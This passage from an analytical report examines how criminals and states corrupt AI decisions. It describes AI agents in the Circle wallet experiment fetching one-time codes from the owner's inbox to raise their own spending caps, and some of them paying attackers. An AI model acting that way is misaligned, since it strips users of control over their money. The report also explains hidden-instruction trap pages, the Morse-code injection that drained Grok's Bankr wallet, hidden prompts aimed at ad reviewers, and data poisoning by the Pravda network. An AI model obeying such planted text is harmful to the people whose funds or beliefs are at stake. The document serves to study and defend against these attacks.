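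The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet is better evidence of impact, because anyone can look up its transactions on the blockchain. It had received payments, but none matched the small amount the page asked for, so Zscaler suspects the payments came from earlier attacks. Some agents may still have paid by card, which wouldn't show up in the wallet.

Zscaler also found an imitation of DeBank, a site where people track their cryptocurrency holdings. Its makers used hidden text to instruct AI systems to recommend it as the real site, presumably to get visitors' logins. None of the 26 models accepted the imitation when they could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown other pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown only the imitation.

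Newer models differ even more. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tests involving dishonest charges and similar tricks, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, passed two. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Of the 141 successful scams recorded, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed one, and an ordinary program could catch both by checking receipts and price lists.

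A fraudster who sets up a trap page can't choose which models visit it. How much he makes depends on how many people give weaker models access to their money, so a perfect score for the best model at resisting such pages does little to discourage him.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

The Russian-language news site The Insider reports that in May 2026 an attacker used a post on the social network X to get an AI system to pay him cryptocurrency worth about $200,000. The money came from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok.

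The wallet was on the platform Bankr, whose bot transfers cryptocurrency when users ask it to in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account got its wallet this way. A Bankr developer said that whoever runs an X account controls its wallet. That rule is reasonable for people, but Grok replies publicly to strangers, so a stranger could influence what its account posted.

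The attack also relied on a membership token in Grok's wallet, which gave the wallet wider rights to transfer money. The attacker posted a transfer request in Morse code, addressed to Bankr's bot, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) values the stolen tokens at about $150,000 and says the attacker sent the membership token to Grok's wallet himself, whereas The Insider reports that he found it already there. If he did send it, Bankr's design let an outsider raise the wallet's permissions before stealing from it.

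Grok only decoded a message, and Bankr's bot carried out an order from an account authorized to give one. The loss came from connecting the two without a check in between. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developers failed to carry that protection over to the latest version and restored it only after the theft.

Bankr's developer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money. DRB's community was to discuss the rest, which it might let him keep as an informal reward for finding the flaw. He would then have made $30,000 to $40,000 for very little work. It isn't clear why he returned so much, but he may have feared being identified, since anyone can trace stolen tokens on a public blockchain.

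An agent can lose even more without an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable* also describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent all its tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated the transfer as an error. A cap on payments or a list of approved recipients could have stopped both this mistaken transfer and the theft from Grok's wallet, because such rules depend only on the amount and the recipient.

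### Spending limits that agents lift themselves

A spending cap protects the user only if the agent can't raise it. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech and Yale with a wallet from the payments company Circle. The wallet's owner can limit what an agent may spend. Before raising the limit, Circle emails the owner a one-time code to confirm that a person has approved the change. The agent in the test could read the owner's email, as many personal assistants can.

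PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set a spending limit of one cent a day and asked an agent to pay three one-cent invoices. The instructions never mentioned the limit. The researchers ran the task 20 times with each of ten leading models, and nine of the ten fetched a code from the inbox and raised the limit in at least one run. The headline is somewhat misleading, because in this part of the test the agents raised the limit while doing a legitimate task, without anyone tricking them.

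When the researchers added an attacker, five of the ten models paid him.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Circle has since added a warning against this set-up to its documentation. The researchers lost only a few cents of their own money, so their experiment demonstrates a weakness rather than a crime. They recommend requiring approval through a channel the agent can't access, and built a phone app on which the user confirms each change with a button or fingerprint.

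### Advertising review, fraud filters and identity checks

Circle's emailed code is an automated check on the wallet's own user. Most automated checks are meant to stop strangers, and a criminal who gets past one can profit without targeting an agent's wallet.

A web page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 offered "military glasses" at a false discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first report of a malicious attempt of this kind outside the laboratory.

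The page contained 24 attempts to sway the reviewer, hidden in different ways. If each had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be a 38% chance that at least one worked. But a reviewer that ignores one hidden instruction will probably ignore the others too, so the extra attempts may have added little.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page got past an advertising checker in actual use. But the incentive is strong, because a platform may show an approved advertisement to thousands of people, and one approval could easily cover the cost of dozens of rejected pages.

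Criminals who steal from banks and shops have to get past fraud filters, and even a slightly weaker filter can be worth a lot to them. Suppose a gang buys 1,000 stolen card numbers for $7 each and tries to take $100 with each one. If the filter stops 95% of the payments, the gang takes $5,000 and loses $2,000 overall. If the gang weakened the filter so that it stopped only 90%, the gang would take $10,000 and make a $3,000 profit. The bank might not notice the change, because the filter would still stop most of the fraud.

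Hershkovitz writes that criminal organisations poison fraud-detection models to make them miss illicit transactions, and that some groups now offer poisoning as a service, renting out access to compromised datasets and models. He doesn't name a bank that lost money this way. Such losses would be hard to recognise, because a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment may not be able to tell whether anyone had tampered with the filter that missed it.

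Tampering with a fraud filter is also a roundabout way to steal. Banks train these filters on their own payment records, which outsiders normally can't change. A criminal would need help from an insider or a supplier, or a way into the bank's systems, and someone who had any of these could often steal money more directly. It is usually easier to leave the filter alone and make the fraud look ordinary, for instance by keeping payments small.

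Someone who shows an identity verification system a forged passport or an artificial face also corrupts its decision in the sense used here. But this kind of fraud is old, and a clerk might have accepted the same passport.

A newer problem for banks is working out whether an AI agent that logs in with the right password is acting for the customer. Breckenridge and colleagues report that some banks, unable to tell authorised agents from rogue ones, have begun to block agents or let them only read account information. These measures also restrict honest customers' agents, so banks that want those customers' business will probably look for a more selective check.

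### Whether criminals would bother

Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to prefer ransomware, while Hershkovitz counts criminals among the plausible attackers. They disagree partly because they have different crimes in mind. Banerjee and Aarne are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, and regard poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt them.

Hershkovitz includes cheaper routes, such as planting material where an AI system will look it up, and attacks on smaller, specialised models, such as a bank's fraud filter. Both views could be right, since a gang might have no reason to tamper with GPT-6 Astra but a good reason to put up a web page for AI agents to read.

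They would still disagree about whether criminals can earn enough from the cheaper routes to be important actors. Hershkovitz's four main case studies don't help much, because none involves criminals acting for money. They cover a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, a Russian propaganda network, and two research demonstrations, one on web datasets and the other on drug doses.

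A gang that can break into a hospital's network and extort millions would gain little from a trap page that collects $3 at a time. It would need about 67,000 such payments to match the $200,000 from Grok's wallet, so skilled attackers are more likely to look for the few agents that control large sums. But many criminals could never run a ransomware attack, and they might compare the trap page with ordinary phishing, or with earning nothing.

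Many people seem willing to try to trick AI agents into making payments. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest that offered a $6,500 prize pool to anyone who could talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden payments. The agent received 4,371 attempts in 1,128 sessions, nearly all in the first week, so the prize money came to about $1.50 per attempt. Many contestants probably took part for fun, and none risked prison, so the contest is better evidence of how many ideas people have for attacks than of how many criminals would carry them out.

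*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions in material that agents read. Together with Forcepoint's repeated templates, this suggests that some of them expect to make money from such attacks. It doesn't show that the attacks make money, because a toolmaker can profit from buyers whose attacks fail, much as GEO vendors can profit from clients who gain nothing.

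So far, the evidence supports Banerjee and Aarne's view of the most advanced models, but it does not rule out cheaper attacks. The theft from Grok's wallet shows that an attack that costs little can bring in a large sum when an agent has money and no effective limit on spending it. The trap page's wallet had received no payment matching the amount requested, which suggests that small-scale fraud was not yet profitable. That could change as users give more agents access to money.

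### Trading on a corrupted recommendation

Criminals can make more money by manipulating share prices than by stealing from agents' wallets. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker might exploit hedge funds that rely on language models for analysis. The attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model becomes too optimistic about certain shares, buys those shares before the model's advice spreads, and sells them after the funds follow the advice and push up the price.

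Manipulating a model's opinion to profit from trades probably wouldn't be worth the trouble. An attacker can't predict how much that opinion will affect real trades, has to time purchases, and could be caught by regulators, who look for unusual trading. Simpler financial crimes also take much less technical work.

Timing is probably the worst of these problems for someone who poisons training data. Suppose he buys $1 million of shares and expects the corrupted model to raise their price by 1%, which would earn him $10,000 before costs. If he has to wait six months for the developer to release the model, the price could easily move by 20% for unrelated reasons, so he would be risking $200,000 to make $10,000.

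Attackers who feed false news to trading agents can choose when to do it. But Wang and Saxena estimate that deceiving one agent would earn them at most about $20, so they would have to deceive thousands at about the same time to make much money. A false story that reached that many agents would probably also reach journalists and the company concerned, who could deny it within minutes.

He also has to trade through a broker, which usually knows its customers' names. Investigators who notice a suspicious price jump can ask who bought just before it, whereas the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet may stay anonymous. This crime is therefore better suited to a dishonest investor with capital and a plausible reason to trade than to a ransomware gang. Hershkovitz mentions manipulated trading algorithms among criminals' aims, but doesn't explain how they would overcome these obstacles.

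### Payment fraud in India without corrupted AI

Criminals can also use AI to steal through payment systems without corrupting anyone else's AI. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, warned of such attacks on banks, financial firms and companies that handle vendor payouts or government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) summarises the warning.

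The attackers changed business records or the rules about who approves what, then let the normal payment process run, so they didn't need to break into the payment software. The payments set off no alarms because they went through trusted systems and the usual approvals. CERT-In blamed weak independent checks on changes to records. It didn't disclose how much money the victims lost and hasn't attributed the attacks to a particular group.

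India's cybercrime coordination centre, I4C, has described AI-assisted attacks on banks and other financial companies that led to unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees (very roughly, hundreds of thousands of dollars). In one such campaign, according to CERT-In, AI agents cut the time between breaking in and doing the damage from days to a few hours. The attackers used AI to break in, and The Hacker News doesn't mention them deceiving any victim's AI system.

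These attacks support Banerjee and Aarne's argument that criminals have better options, at least for groups that can break into a company's network. An intruder who can change a supplier's bank details doesn't need to spend months poisoning a fraud model.

They also show that such a group would have to change little if the victim replaced its human approvers with an AI agent. The agent would read the same altered records and might approve the same payments. In that case, the intruder would corrupt an AI-driven decision without planning to, and perhaps without knowing that an AI had made it.

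## States that try to shape what public chatbots say

A government that wants foreigners to believe something has little left to do once a chatbot tells them it is true, whereas a criminal who corrupts an AI system's output still has to find a way to make money from it.

Governments have long used broadcasters, websites and fake social media accounts to reach foreign readers. Someone who opens the website of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, can see who runs it and judge its claims accordingly. If a chatbot repeats those claims, she gets them from a product she chose and probably trusts with other questions. According to *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, and most AI queries end without the user clicking a link.

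One page can also affect what chatbots tell everyone who asks about its subject. Indicator reports that Hal Triedman of Cornell Tech and his colleagues added as few as 13 words to a Reddit or Wikipedia page that deep-research agents rely on. The agents then recommended things that don't exist, including a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin.

LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report on the Pravda network by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The network is the most closely studied suspected case.

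### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that copy pro-Russian material, translate it by machine and publish it as news for a particular country or language. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 and named the wider operation Portal Kombat. Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

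In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers. The full text, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2025), identifies TigerWeb's owner as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer who used to work for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. The title describes the network as well-funded, but the report gives no budget for it, and software that copies and translates articles may cost little to run.

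The sites only republish material from Russian media, such as RT, the news agency TASS and Tsargrad TV, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project found a Chinese article on the site for Taiwan that misspelt the abbreviation BRICS as "BRIKS", which is how a machine would render the Russian spelling.

Viginum's first report covered five sites, which had posted over 150,000 articles in less than three months. By June 2024 the network had 59 domains and subdomains. By early 2025 it had 182, which made up 97 distinct sites. Some of the newer sites focus on an organisation, such as NATO, or a politician, such as Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

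Sadeghi and Blachez's figure for the network's 2024 output, 3.6 million articles, is really an estimate of its yearly rate as of early 2025. The American Sunlight Project looked at ten randomly chosen sites for 48 hours each in January or early February 2025, found an average of 213 articles per site, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site alone published more than half of the articles in the sample. The true rate was probably higher, because the site for the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites together.

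Hardly anyone reads the sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites link to had eight subscribers or fewer.

Chatbots reach these pages mainly by searching the web. Viginum found that the network's makers had optimised the sites for search engines, so a Pravda page may appear in a chatbot's search results, and the chatbot may then summarise or cite it.

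Viginum also found articles from the Pravda network cited as sources on Wikipedia. Volunteers may take longer to remove a footnote to an unfamiliar news site than to remove vandalism, because the footnote is less conspicuous. An assistant can then repeat the sentence the footnote supports without opening a Pravda page.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, points out that a developer can block a known domain immediately. But NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains, and blocking all of them would still leave the same stories on the sites it copies from.

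### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Three audits have measured how often chatbots support false Russian claims. Sadeghi and Blachez published the highest figure, about 33%, in March 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), reported the lowest, 5%, from questions asked in April 2025. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, reported 16.6%.

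The Demos audit used 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, rather than claims from the Pravda network. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organisation in 2021. Both the US and the EU have sanctioned the foundation.

| Audit | Answers | Questions | Supported the claim | Cited the Russian sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
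| NewsGuard | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 33.6% | 12.4% linked to a false Pravda story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% | 8% |
| Miller and colleagues | 3,000 from 5 models | 50 claims, in three languages | 16.6%, including answers that treated the source as legitimate | 437 different links |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots three times: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted to produce misinformation and sometimes included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. One of its questions was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban.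 Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it.

NewsGuard's headline figure combines all three kinds of question. With invented numbers for illustration, if chatbots supported 5% of the claims when a neutral user asked and 48% in each of the other two cases, the average would be about 34%. That is close to what NewsGuard reported, even though chatbots would have supported the claims for neutral users no more often than in the other audit.

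The third kind of question measures misuse of a chatbot rather than corruption, so only the other two matter here.

Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its coding scheme, so outsiders can't recalculate the rate without the third kind. In an informal check, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine and got mainstream explanations from both, as one would expect from so broad a question.

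The audits also differ in what they count as a failure. NewsGuard included answers that repeated a claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. In their audit, about ten answers did not confirm a claim but presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those as failures would have raised the rate from 5% to about 7%, so this difference in scoring explains only a small part of the gap.

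Users' exposure to Pravda also depends on which chatbot they use. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, Grok gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited it. About 27% of Copilot's answers in the audit cited Pravda, compared with an average of 8% across the four chatbots.

Some of the models in the Demos audit differ from what most people use. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the researchers had tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. That model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had cited the fake foundation as evidence that processed human meat was going to warehouses at the Ukrainian front. Mistral objected that the researchers had tested its raw model, which lacks the built-in checks of its finished product.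 Both companies have an interest in saying this, but the 16.6% may well overstate the risk to people who use the finished products.

### Whether the false answers came from the planted sites

A chatbot that repeats a claim spread by the Pravda network may have got it elsewhere, since the network copies its stories from other sources. In its full report, NewsGuard counted 151 answers that repeated a false claim, but only 56 that linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. Two of the ten chatbots don't show their sources, so they may have used Pravda pages undetected. Still, many of the false answers could have come from other websites, from training, or from the chatbot's tendency to accept what a question assumes.

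The audit by Alyukov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 416 answers (about 1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The Demos researchers chose claims from specific articles and recorded links to the source, so they could tie the claims more closely to it. In 30.9% of cases the answer discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, objects that the researchers never tested whether the models retrieved the claims or had learned them in training. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can block a website far more easily than remove something a model has learned.

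### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a user asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, an assistant will find plenty of articles from established media. But if the question is whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, the assistant may find little except the Pravda story that makes the claim, and has to base its answer on that.

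Their results fit this explanation. Three questions about well-known claims led to no Pravda links in 96 answers. Five questions from NewsGuard's report led to 14 links in 160 answers, and five about obscure Pravda stories led to 20 in 160.

Planted pages also face strong competition on well-covered news. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the British think tank IPPR studied ChatGPT, Perplexity and two Google services and found that, on average, 34% of each service's links to journalism went to a single news brand. It will probably be hard to get a Pravda article into an answer about an election that the BBC and the Guardian have covered.

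Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as alternatives. A data void can explain why a chatbot cites a Pravda page even if somebody published that page to groom chatbots. A propagandist who understood data voids would try to fill them. The researchers accept that a campaign could do this but doubt that Pravda does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that translates everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without targeting them.

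The audit also covers only 13 questions. Asking each one 32 times shows how consistently the chatbots answer it, but is weak evidence about how they answer other questions. All 13 were in English, and the gaps are probably wider in languages with fewer reliable news sites.

The Pravda network's method may be a poor one, because its sites mostly carry copies, which added little in the search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues. Apparent agreement between sources worked in that experiment, and the Foundation to Battle Injustice seems closer to that approach. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes the Foundation's content as spread over a set of sites that reinforce one another, so that one source looks like many.

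### Pravda pages in training data

Propaganda may also reach models through their training data. Many developers use Common Crawl as a source of this data. DFRLab searched it for pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 as of November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by providing a directory of its pages.

Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers, partly because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a model. That experiment is a poor guide here because its trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, whereas Pravda's articles compete with a great deal of other text on most of the many subjects they cover.

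DFRLab also tested what a model had learned. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been trained as an assistant, and checked whether the model could continue the text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

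But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from a website run by Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab couldn't properly test Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

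A model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about them. A test of grooming would have to put the same questions to two models, one trained with the Pravda pages and one without. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study this route more directly in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They point out that earlier work on poisoning pretraining data mostly exploited established sources like Wikipedia, which are unlike most of the web.

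### What the operators may be trying to do

The American Sunlight Project considers three possible purposes for the Pravda network, and more than one may apply. Its operators may want language models to absorb the articles. They may want to saturate the internet so that people and other websites come across the material. They may also want readers to see the same claim in several places, because people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly.

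The main reason to think the sites were built for machines is that they work so badly for human readers. They have no search function, photographs overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. After nearly two years, there was no sign that anyone was trying to attract a bigger audience. But a careless contractor could also have produced sites like these if the client judged the work by the number of articles.

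The American Sunlight Project also relies on timing, dating the network to February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and a footnote in the American Sunlight Project's report gives early 2022. The dates may refer to different parts of Portal Kombat. If the 2022 dates are right, the operation can't have begun as a response to ChatGPT, though its owners could have adapted it later.

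John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, made the best-known statement of intent. According to Sadeghi and Blachez, he told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan has his own fake local news sites, and NewsGuard doesn't claim that he runs the Pravda network. His speech shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but it isn't evidence of what TigerWeb was trying to do.

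The strongest evidence of intent concerns another organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions for its influence operations. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 documents leaked from the firm. According to The Cipher Brief's summary of Bloomberg's account, a programme called "Project 2026" consists of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. Its stated aim is to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war and its leaders. If the documents are genuine, at least one Russian contractor has planned to influence AI systems. But these are still plans, possibly written to impress a client, so they provide little evidence of results.

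Demos's evidence of intent is weaker than it looks. Its researchers found that 98% of the foundation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and took this as a sign that the pages were meant for machines. *Haversack of RAG* reports that a common WordPress plug-in applies this setting by default, and that the setting also appears on Demos's own page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it. The blogger is openly contemptuous of Demos, but anyone can check this in the pages' source code. If he is right, the setting shows only that the foundation used ordinary software.

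The main audience may instead be in the West or in Moscow. *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera opinion piece, mentions the view that the Pravda network exists to signal Russia's influence to Western observers. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor could show his funders a Western report that a third of chatbot answers repeat his stories, whether or not his stories caused those answers.

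### China, Iran and other governments

DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media content through sites that look independent. Common Crawl had archived many of its sites, but the pages DFRLab checked were empty. The sites load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run such scripts. Anyone building a network to influence chatbots would be unlikely to make this mistake, so Glassbridge was probably meant for people.

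Paid press releases on the same sites load without the script, and one of them reached a model. It promoted a documentary on the Iraq war by China's state broadcaster CGTN, and came out as President Biden prepared for a summit on democracy in 2023. Llama 3.1 405B Base reproduced it almost word for word. The model also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from the PR firms' commercial announcements, which suggests that Meta's filters missed both kinds of release.

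There is less public evidence about Iran. According to an article in Lawfare, NewsGuard's monthly chatbot tests include false claims from pro-Russian, pro-Chinese and pro-Iranian sources. But if a chatbot repeats a pro-Iranian claim, that doesn't show that anyone in Iran was trying to influence the chatbot.

Much of the research on foreign propaganda, including Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) on China and Russia, is about governments that use AI themselves. A government can use a language model to write a thousand articles without caring whether they ever reach another model.

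Governments can also influence chatbots' answers without planting anything. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, leaves open whether developers intended this. The models may have learned it from text written in countries where criticism is dangerous. In that case, a government that censors its press for domestic reasons could unintentionally affect what chatbots tell foreigners.

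Any government, authoritarian or not, could hire a GEO company. Miller counts more than 50 such companies worldwide. He told Euronews that Demos doesn't accuse them of conducting information warfare for states, but that their skills "could very easily be diverted". An allied government that commissioned articles about its own war might regard this as ordinary public relations. Martinez proposes testing companies on whether the facts are true and whether readers can see who paid, and the same tests would apply just as well to that government.

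### From a distorted answer to a distorted decision

A false answer corrupts a decision only if somebody asks the question, believes the answer and acts differently because of it. The audits measure none of these steps, because researchers wrote all the questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users had used them for political information, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

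People also learn from chatbots' answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, found that talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching for themselves. People can presumably learn false things from chatbots too, but the study didn't test planted propaganda, and learning something doesn't necessarily change how someone votes.

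A campaign to spread false answers through chatbots can end up changing very few votes, because it loses people at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million voters use chatbots for political information, and 2% of them ask about a subject on which a planted site dominates the results. Of those 20,000 people, 5% get a false answer, 20% of those believe it, and 5% of the believers vote differently. The campaign has changed ten votes. If 33% got a false answer, which is NewsGuard's rate, it would have changed 66. The number of people who ask such questions therefore matters more to an election than the dispute between the audits, and nobody outside the AI companies knows that number.

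Alyukov and colleagues think few users see state propaganda in chatbots' answers. A user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. A typical voter doesn't ask, for example, whether a particular missile killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy.

Someone who does ask a chatbot about such a claim is more likely to be a journalist, a researcher or an official's assistant, and a false answer to one of them could spread further. If a journalist repeats the claim in a respectable newspaper, chatbots will then have a respectable source for it. The Cipher Brief describes a similar route for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that Bloomberg has linked to more than 190 false stories since 2023. A fake witness makes a claim in a video, minor blogs and Telegram channels spread it, and a careless Western outlet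 picks it up after its Russian origin is no longer visible.

A state may also want to shift opinion rather than change a particular decision. If it aims to make foreigners slightly more doubtful about helping Ukraine, thousands of small effects could add up without changing any one person's vote. Such an effect would be very hard to detect or disprove.

An experiment could show how far a false answer moves a decision. Researchers could give some people answers based on planted pages and others answers based on reliable ones, then ask both groups to make the same choice, such as how to divide a donation between two charities. The experiment would not show how often people get false answers. For that, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

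## What past cyber operations show about falsifying what decision-makers see

States and criminals used false data to deceive people and machines long before chatbots existed. Their operations show how much effort some attackers will put into getting someone to base a decision on false information, and what those attackers gained, but not how well an attack on a language model would work.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

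Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it very fast, and their rotors break easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in the code.

The earlier attack targeted the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of the plant's sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms received normal pressure readings as the real pressure rose. The plant's control program kept running, but it responded to the recording, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

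Each stage of the plant also had a small controller that opened an exhaust valve when the pressure got too high. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers read any pressure as normal. The controllers would then have worked as designed and left the valves shut. An AI purchasing agent that pays a doctored invoice fails in much the same way.

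In 2009 the attackers switched to a cruder method. They sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. This attack suspended the plant's control program, so a screen showing rotor speeds would have kept displaying the last normal values. Langner found that only the earlier pressure attack replayed recorded readings, though many accounts claim this one did too.

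No government has formally admitted to Stuxnet, but the evidence of American involvement is strong, and journalists usually name Israel as a partner. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the attackers registered internet domains for Stuxnet in November 2005. President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results of an early 2006 test in the United States. The first known sample of the code dates from 2007.

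Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the software on a working copy of the Iranian equipment filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react differently. The attackers got the software into Natanz through contractors, who were easier to infect than the plant and carried their laptops and USB sticks inside.

It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. Those cascades held about 1,800 centrifuges, at 164 each, though not all of them necessarily broke. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years, but warns that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

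Iran's centrifuges often broke even without sabotage, at up to 10% a year. For the roughly 4,000 machines running in mid-2010, that would be about one failure a day. Langner believes the attackers took advantage of this. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have looked for the cause and probably found it. A steady run of unexplained failures could instead make the engineers doubt their own competence.

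### Falsified calculations in fast16

An older and less famous piece of malicious software, fast16, comes closer to corrupting a decision in the sense used here. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne identified the software, which dates from 2005 and changed the results of high-precision calculations. It could spread to every computer in a facility, so an engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's machine would have got the same wrong answer.

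Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the target programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials and explosions. Fast16 altered a program's instructions as the computer read them from disk. According to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026), it acted only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion, as in a nuclear weapon, so car-crash simulations would never have given false results. Like the backdoors described earlier, fast16 stayed dormant until a rare signal appeared.

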